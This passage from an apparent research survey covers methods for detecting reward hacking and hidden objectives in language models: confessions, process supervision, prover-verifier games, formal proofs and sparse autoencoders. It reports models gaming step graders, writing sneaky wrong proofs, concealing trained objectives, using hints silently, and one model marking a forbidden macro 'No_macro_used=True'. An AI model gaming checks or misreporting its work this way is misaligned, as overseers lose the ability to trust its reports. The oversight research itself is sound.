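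Unlike reading the reasoning, confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they might remain useful if models come to write down less of their reasoning. The same network writes the answer and the confession, and it can draw on its activations from the answer while it confesses. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested how much this access helps.

### Other ways to train a report

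In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) taught GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors and tested whether it would then admit to hidden goals. They used 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In both cases the model learned to reply honestly when asked whether its answer was true.

The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a secret goal and an order not to reveal it. In one, it had to book flights for a group while secretly choosing only American Airlines, which cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal when asked. Afterwards, its F1 score for admitting to one rose from 0 to 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model gave more denials when the interrogation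 began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

These results are stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because the model had been instructed to lie. But it could read the secret goal in its instructions, whereas a model that learned a reward hack during training has no such text to read. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, address that harder case with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a trained model. The adapter makes the model describe behaviour it picked up in fine-tuning. It detected all seven behaviours the researchers had implanted and made about half as many false claims as an earlier adapter. A developer needs the fine-tuning data to build it.

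It is still uncertain whether a report needs its own channel. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making models honest, using a range of models that lie. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of it. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings. Training a model to make honest statements in a special section of its output did no better than making it more honest in general.

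OpenAI's method rewards confessions and answers separately but trains the same weights for both, so training for honesty could in principle make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping the weights trained for honest reporting in an adapter that is switched off while the model answers. Dietz, who led the project, reports 96% accuracy at detecting reward hacks in a model that Anthropic had trained to resist such detection.

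Merely asking for a report seems to achieve less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call, in which the model, without special training, wrote a record in the same pass as its answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it offered little independent evidence.

### Acting on a confession

A model confesses after it has finished the work. This is early enough to keep a bad patch out of a project, but too late if an agent has already deleted a database. Li and colleagues also found that their model completed its secret goals about as often after the training as before.

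OpenAI calls confessions a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and does not report using them in a released model in either of its accounts. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that they still hoped to train at a larger scale.

During training, a developer can use confessions to find and repair a faulty reward, just as they can use the admissions from verbalization fine-tuning. But if they lowered the reward for answers the model confesses to faking, they would break the separation between the confession and the answer's reward, which the method depends on.

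## Grading each written step of a proof or solution

A developer can require a model to submit its steps along with its answer, so that a grader can judge the work directly instead of asking the model to confess to cheating. Process supervision gives the model training feedback on each step, so a right answer reached by a wrong step loses credit.

Take the bookshelf problem, where a model copied the answer 48 from the problem's number and bent its derivation to fit. Suppose a grader estimates the probability that each step is correct (the scores are invented):

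| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Treat the books that must stand together as blocks | 0.99 |
| Multiply the arrangements: 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 | 0.98 |
| This equals 48 | 0.20 |
| So there are 48 arrangements | 0.95 |

A common way to score the whole solution is to multiply the step scores, which gives 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18. An outcome reward would have given it full marks because its final answer, 48, is correct. The expression in the second step equals 96, so it must be wrong too. This grader missed that error, but it caught the false multiplication, which was enough to give the solution a low score.

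### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion weights. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers trained a step grader on the resulting 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. They trained another grader only on whether the final answer was right.

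The middle column below covers only solutions whose final answer was correct.

| Training, and how the system chose among 96 attempts | Right answer, but a wrong step | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions, majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final answers only, answer-trained grader | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step grader | 3.8% | 12.9% |
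| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the answer-trained grader | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A developer who checked only answers would have seen almost no difference between the first two rows, although the model trained on final answers made far more hidden mistakes. Surprisingly, the grader in the last row, which was trained without step labels, did as well as the one trained on them. Its verdicts matched the step labels more closely than the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the dataset. In short problems with whole-number answers, a wrong step probably seldom leads to the right number, so the answer is a good guide to the steps. It would stop being a good guide if the model could exploit a loophole such as a leaked answer.

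The figures for wrong steps are also noisy because raters disagreed about what counts as a mistake. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if it counted only errors both raters saw, and 22.8% if it counted every error either rater saw.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison using about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Here step grading clearly improved the final answers too. When the step grader chose among many attempts at each problem, the system solved 78% of a representative sample.

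### How models exploit a step grader

A step grader is usually a language model, so a model that trains against it can learn its weaknesses. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such graders bring back the "gameability and opacity" that automatic checks had removed from grading final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can raise its step scores without reasoning any better.

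*ScalePRM* (2025) documents three ways in which this happened during training on mathematics:

- With no rules about format, models appended unrelated problems that they had already solved.
- When the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. In the bookshelf example the average is 0.78, and ten trivial extra steps at 0.99 would raise it to 0.93 without repairing anything.
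- When the method divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into a single step, which could then earn the full 1.0.

Multiplying the step scores would not reward padding, but it would favor fewer, larger steps, which are harder to check. Fifty sound steps scored at 0.98 each, for example, multiply to only 0.36. These faults seem manageable when someone looks for them. On competition problems, training with ScalePRM's grader even beat training on known final answers.

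A grader's errors of judgement are harder to notice than padding, which is obvious to anyone who reads the solution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied graders that mark an answer against a list of criteria, a method similar to grading steps. During training, the rate at which models received credit that stronger graders would have withheld rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with a weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with a stronger grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

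Researchers seldom know the true quality of every attempt in a training run, so they usually infer hacking from tests afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a model explains a decision under a written policy, and a program can exactly check both the decision and the reasons. Its experiments trained models with 4 billion weights against deliberately faulty graders while the exact checker scored every attempt. The main result, as the title says, is that graders that give credit too readily get hacked. This makes sense because training reinforces whatever earns credit, so a model will repeat a bad attempt that the grader wrongly accepts, whereas wrongly rejecting a good attempt only wastes that attempt.

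*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These harder problems are the ones a developer would most want help checking.

### Training a strong model to convince a weak one

Training a grader against a model that tries to fool it can make the grader more robust. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with two models from the GPT-4 family. The large prover writes solutions to grade-school problems. The small verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment, estimates whether each solution is correct. It is trained only on whether final answers were right, without labels for individual steps.

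The researchers wanted two properties. Completeness means that the prover solves the problems and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that sets out to deceive it. To approach both, they had the prover play two roles under different prompts. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover should write incorrect ones that it accepts. If $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem, the reward is

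$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

After each round, the sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. On a question whose answer is 45, an early sneaky solution wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows a later one with an error that is much easier to overlook. It did all its arithmetic correctly but multiplied by 5 where the problem called for 3.

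The rule prioritizes being convincing over being correct. A helpful solution that is right but hard to follow gets −1, while a wrong one with a score slightly above average is penalized less. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that prioritized correctness, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning any mathematics.

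The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each. Training on final answers alone had made the prover accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from the model before this training. After training with the game instead, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often. Text written for a small model also suited people, which is good news because nobody had trained the prover on human judgements of clarity.

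OpenAI says, however, that the game improved accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone, and the researchers call the shortfall a "legibility tax". The results also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

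Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's approval, whether or not its answer was correct. At first, the prover learned to win that approval while getting more than 80% of the problems wrong. Adding its solutions to the verifier's training data generally meant that the prover took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, and some verifiers were eventually not fooled for a full 8,000 training steps. But contractors did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, although that comparison comes from a flawed pilot study.

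The legibility tax may arise because the model has to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026) separated these tasks in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. They put the tax in OpenAI's experiment at 20 points (60% accuracy against 80%). In their experiment, with a much weaker model, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because the prover in the ordinary game had no room to think before writing its proof.

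Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, whether or not it follows the solver's reasoning. In the theoretical version of the game, when the solver is wrong, the translator's task is to argue for a false answer as convincingly as it can, and the design relies on the verifier not to be convinced.

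### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grader's grader

A proof problem usually has no final answer to check, because the question already states what the model must prove. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to judge them.

The researchers first trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

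This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the faults and still collect the full reward. As in the bookshelf problem, the answer would be right but the reasons made up. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. When the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier had been trained to raise that rating, a fresh check by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

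The proof writer, or generator, had a similar weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding the assessment too. If $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's score for its own proof, and $m$ the rating of its written self-criticism, a response in the required format earns

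$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

With $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and nothing for claiming that a failed proof is correct. A correct proof earns far more, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers. The prompt also includes a warning against cheating: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

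But the formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the generator detects a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed. Its reward is 1.00 if it leaves the flaw out and gives itself a 1, but 0.76 if it reports the flaw and gives itself a 0. OpenAI's confessions have a similar weakness.

The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator. For each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If enough confirmed analyses supported the lowest score, the proof got that score as its label. If no run found a genuine fault, the label was 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed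 well with expert judgement. However, if every run misses a flaw, the flawed proof is used in training as an example of a perfect one.

For the hardest competition problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the proof with the highest score:

| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
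| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

Both olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These grades are stronger evidence than the paper's other comparisons, many of which rely on DeepSeek's own verifier. The fully solved problems passed all 64 of the model's checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. That is encouraging for honest self-assessment, but there were only four problems it didn't fully solve. None of them contained a planted shortcut, so the results show that the model can catch mistakes but don't test whether it can catch cheating.

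### Why a proof may be graded and a chain of thought left alone

Grading a model's written steps is mostly compatible with the advice to keep graders away from its reasoning, as long as the work it submits is separate from its thinking. The advice matters because OpenAI's coding agent, when its written thoughts affected its reward, learned to cheat without mentioning it in those thoughts. In the experiments of Uesato's and Kirchner's teams, one text served as both the model's thinking and its submitted work. DeepSeek instead prompts its model to put the proof and self-assessment in the final response, and the verifier grades those. Kirchner's team also recommended separating the thinking from the submitted work, because pressure on the chain of thought might reduce accuracy and teach a model to hide its intentions.

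A proof is useful because a reader can check it without trusting its author. A false step is false regardless of the reasoning behind it, and the error stays in the written proof, where a better grader can find it. But once a penalty has removed a sentence like "Let's hack" from a model's chain of thought, a better grader can't recover it.

Grading may still make submitted work persuasive instead of true, as the game without roles did. Even a flawless proof need not show how the model found its answer. Kim and Lee's translator writes an argument for an answer it has been given, and a model could likewise read 48 off the problem number and then construct a valid derivation. A step grader would be right to pass that derivation. This does no harm to someone who only wants to know how many arrangements there are, but a tester such as METR would learn as little from the derivation as from a copied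 patch.

The separation is also imperfect. The same weights write both the proof and the chain of thought, so training on one may change the other, as Greenblatt suspects has happened in Claude models. A developer who grades proofs would still need to measure whether the chain of thought can be monitored.

### Proofs that a program checks

The strictest way to grade steps is to check them with a proof assistant, such as Lean, instead of a language model. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The writer has to use a formal language and cannot justify a step by writing "clearly, the same holds for B".

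*Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. Line 1 assumes A, and line 2 assumes B. Line 3 states A, citing line 1. Line 4 concludes that B implies A, citing lines 2 and 3. A program can check each citation without knowing what A and B mean, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

Formal proofs used to be far beyond most models, and they are still harder to write than informal ones. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but needed intensive computation. A year later, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems formally, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language. Formal tools can also help when the final proof is informal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mentions work from 2026 that trains step graders using formal tools instead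 of human annotators.

A model can still exploit weaknesses in the set-up around the proof assistant. For example, Lean issues only a warning when a proof fills a gap with `sorry`, so the scoring program has to reject proofs that contain it. A harder problem is that Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, which may not match the intended one.

Suppose a developer wants a proof that the date function handles leap years, and the formal statement is that February has 29 days in every year divisible by four. A model could write a function that meets this statement and prove that it does. Lean would accept every step, but the function would be wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. If the model also writes the statement and is rewarded whenever the proof compiles, training will favour statements that are easy to prove over ones that capture what the developer meant. Someone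 who knows what the function is for has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

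## Sparse autoencoders for finding and removing a shortcut after training

A model may leave a shortcut out of everything it writes, including chains of thought, confessions and proofs, but its activations can still carry traces of the shortcut. Wu and Tang detected such traces with a "shortcut direction", but to compute it they had to know what kind of behaviour they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activations into recognisable parts without being given a description of them in advance. If one of these parts represents a shortcut, a developer can subtract it while the model runs.

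### How an SAE takes an activation apart

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because the network uses it for many unrelated things. Researchers therefore use an SAE to find features. Each feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list, and tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

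If $x$ is the list of numbers for one token, the SAE first computes a value for every feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c).$$

The SAE learns $W$, $b$ and $c$ in training. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The SAE then rebuilds the activations from these values:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

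$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Without the penalty, the SAE could describe every token with thousands of features at once, which would be as hard to read as the original numbers. Suppose the activations contain an amount $a$ of a single feature. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore shrinks strong features a little and sets weak ones to zero.

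To remove feature $j$, a developer subtracts its contribution from the activations and lets the model carry on from there:

$$x' = x - f_j v_j.$$

In an invented example, the activations are $x = (1.3, 1.6, 0.9)$ and $b = 0$. The SAE finds a feature for editing tests, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 2, and a feature for calendar dates, with direction (0, 0, 1) and value 1. Its reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), with an error of (0.1, 0, −0.1). Removing the test-editing feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) from $x$ and leaves (0.1, 0, 0.9). This result still contains the calendar feature and the small part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct.

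### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this subtraction to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million weights, and trained SAEs on the outputs of the components in each layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activations.

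The classifier used the model's activations on a short biography to predict whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by recognising gender alone. A coding agent is in a similar position when its reward depends on tests that both an honest fix and a cheat can pass.

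To find out which features mattered, the researchers estimated the causal effect of each one. If $m$ measures how well the classifier does on an example, the effect of feature $j$ is the change in $m$ when its value drops to zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the change from the slope of $m$:

$$\text{effect}_j \approx -f_j \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}.$$

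For example, if $m$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of a feature whose value is 2, removing the feature should lower $m$ by about 0.6. A single slope underestimated some effects in the early layers, so the researchers combined slopes from ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

This left 67 features with large effects. The researchers read the passages in which each feature was most active and looked at which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They removed these 55 and then, as an optional step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

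They tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Right profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
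| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although none of its training labels separated profession from gender. Removing neurons, the individual numbers in the activations, worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. They could not choose neurons by interpreting them because almost none made sense. On a scale from 0 to 100 for ease of interpretation, human raters gave the most influential features in this task an average of 81.5 and the most influential neurons an average of 36.0.

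The experiment demonstrates the method well, but under easy conditions. The researchers had created the bias, so they knew gender was the likely cause when they sorted the features. Gender-related features are also easy to recognise because the vocabulary is obvious. The ranking also covers only behaviour that occurs in the examples used to compute it. If a coding agent cheats on one task in a thousand, the sample might contain no cheating, and the responsible features would then show no effect.

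### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tried a harder search, in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that it had trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the model from Claude Haiku 3.5. First, it trained the model on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The company then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover the single objective behind the odd behaviour, which was to get high scores from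 reward models by exploiting their errors.

SAEs helped, mainly by leading auditors to the training documents. Researchers found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. In later tests, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work partly as an elaborate search tool for incriminating data. Such a tool would still be useful to a developer who has the training data, but it would be less useful against a reward hack that a model learned by trial and error, because no document describes the hack.

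Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with automated auditors and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably improve the auditors' success, whichever other tools they had. It exposed features for individual quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected the quirks.

### A small model that used hints in silence

In the 2026 workshop paper *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar looked for a shortcut much closer to the ones in earlier experiments on hints. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint in its chain of thought.

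Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that also describe activations with a few features but use them to predict what several later layers compute. The transcoders came from the original Gemma model, before it learned to use hints. Singhal and Kumar reasoned that where these transcoders failed to reproduce the trained model's activations, the training must have added something new. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, number 478 in layer 15 and number 317 in layer 12, were active in the trained model on every prompt they tested and never in the original model.

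This shows where the network changed, but gives much less evidence about what changed. The pattern of failures was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (a correlation of 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof that the model conceals a hint in the same way whatever the hint says. But training could have produced a similar correlation by changing the form of the answers in both conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the transcoders cannot distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format. The part of the signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from training. The two features may therefore not be responsible for the shortcut, and a developer who removed them might break the model's answer format without changing its use of hints.

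### The case for a simpler tool

If a developer already knows which behaviour to look for, a linear probe may work better than an SAE. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods at recognising harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, and the researchers kept certain jailbreaks and sources of prompts out of training to test each method on unfamiliar cases.

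The linear probe classified unfamiliar prompts better than a classifier built on a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because using few features would leave less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

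The SAE caused part of the trouble by discarding information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE may also have lacked a feature for harmful intent, or the model may not represent harmful intent as one simple thing. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

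SAEs helped the researchers find a fault in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at recognising harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the probe, so the probe's success was partly due to the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can find such accidental patterns about as well.

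Smith's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results but still recommended SAEs for exploring failures that nobody understands. Anthropic has continued to develop them, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. These positions are partly compatible. A probe is accurate and takes little compute, but someone has to supply examples of the cheat, so it can't be used to search for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The evidence that an SAE can do so is limited, since the auditors' success depended on the SAE's training data.

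A more ambitious use of SAEs has produced weak results. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to measure whether a model agrees with a user while representing the user as wrong. They first asked the model neutral questions about true and false claims and found a combination of SAE features that separated the two. They then had a simulated user assert a false answer, and the model explained its view and gave a verdict. Their metric is

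$$H = T - F,$$

where $T$ is the truth score when the model considers the correct answer under neutral questioning, and $F$ is the average truth score over its explanation to the user. Both are standardised, so a model with $T = 1.2$ and $F = -0.8$ has a gap of 2.0. A large gap should mean that the explanation departs from what the model represents as true.

The baseline in the table compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible verdicts before it writes anything. An AUC below 0.5 means a measure tends to rank cases in the wrong order, so the last column shows the baseline's AUC with its ranking reversed.

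| Model | Hypocrisy Gap (5–95% interval) | Baseline | Baseline reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For Qwen, Shiromani and colleagues' metric does only as well as the reversed baseline and the interval includes chance, although they say the metric consistently beats the baseline. The result for Gemma is better, but a monitor with an AUC of 0.73 would still rank an honest run above a dishonest one more than a quarter of the time. The researchers note that their truth score may partly reflect the wording of the neutral questions, and that averaging over a whole explanation blurs its stages together.

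### When a feature responds to a word

People usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and the name can be wrong. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that previous methods would label as "reasoning". A developer might hope to use such a feature to tell whether a model worked out an answer or only wrote text that looked like reasoning.

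The researchers ran 22 experiments with different models, layers and collections of reasoning text. In each, they picked the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated a feature, such as "wait", into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. A language model then wrote counterexamples to test features that had stayed inactive. In one example, a casual complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a feature, while the start of an argument about a rational number does not. None of the features they examined passed all their tests for tracking reasoning itself.

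Their standard was strict because they tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest effect. A feature that reacts to "wait" could also react to something more interesting. But they give a plausible reason to expect the problem, which comes from the penalty in the SAE's loss. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, so that the SAE deletes anything weaker than 0.5, and the relevant directions are at right angles. A cue word with a strength of 2 in one direction keeps 1.5. A reasoning pattern with the same total strength, spread evenly over 100 directions, has a strength of only $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ in each, and the SAE deletes all of it.

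This suggests that SAEs should work best on cheating that takes a standard form. A feature that responds to `exit(0)` would be useful even if it recognised only the text of the command. A special case added for one date has no such signature, because the same kind of code appears in honest work.

### Why removing a feature may leave the shortcut

Even if a feature is named correctly, editing it may not remove the shortcut completely. In the experiments by Marks and colleagues, the SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The model uses this remainder, since its performance fell sharply when the researchers removed it from the main stream of information between layers. A shortcut could partly depend on the same remainder, which nobody can interpret. In the example with three numbers, the activations left after the edit, (0.1, 0, 0.9), still point slightly along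 the direction that the developer tried to remove.

The network may also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like...". One group of features detected the number of the subject and directly promoted matching verbs. Another first carried the number to the end of the inserted clause. Removing either group alone could leave the other working. Gender was similarly spread across features, since 55 had to be removed to bring the classifier close to chance.

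Removing a feature can also damage honest work. An SAE with 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in the activation vector can't keep all the directions at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, subtracting a feature with a value of 2 along one also lowers the activations by 0.6 along the other. A feature may also have legitimate uses. A coding agent needs to represent test files to run them, so removing everything about tests might stop much of the useful work along with the cheating.

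A developer can tell whether the edit worked only by measuring behaviour afterwards. Marks and colleagues had a balanced set for this. For the date function, hidden tests on other leap years could show whether the edited agent now repairs the code, but not whether it had copied the known fix. Testing an edit meant to stop copying would require tasks with no solution to copy, or a record of the files the agent opened.

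### Describing activations in sentences

Researchers at Anthropic have tried replacing the SAE's fixed list of features with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations. If $h$ is the original list of numbers and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward for a description is

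$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a description is judged by how well the activations can be reconstructed from it. Training could therefore favor descriptions that people can't read. In early experiments without preparatory training, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both parts on summaries of the text that precedes each token, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of those summaries. Reconstruction explains 30–40% of the variation in the activations at the end of this first stage, and this later rises to 60–80%.

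Anthropic used the NLA while testing Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and added the variable `No_macro_used=True` to its script. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes the NLA's descriptions as including "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Reading the chain of thought fails in cases like this, though checking the variable against the code would also have shown that it was misleading.

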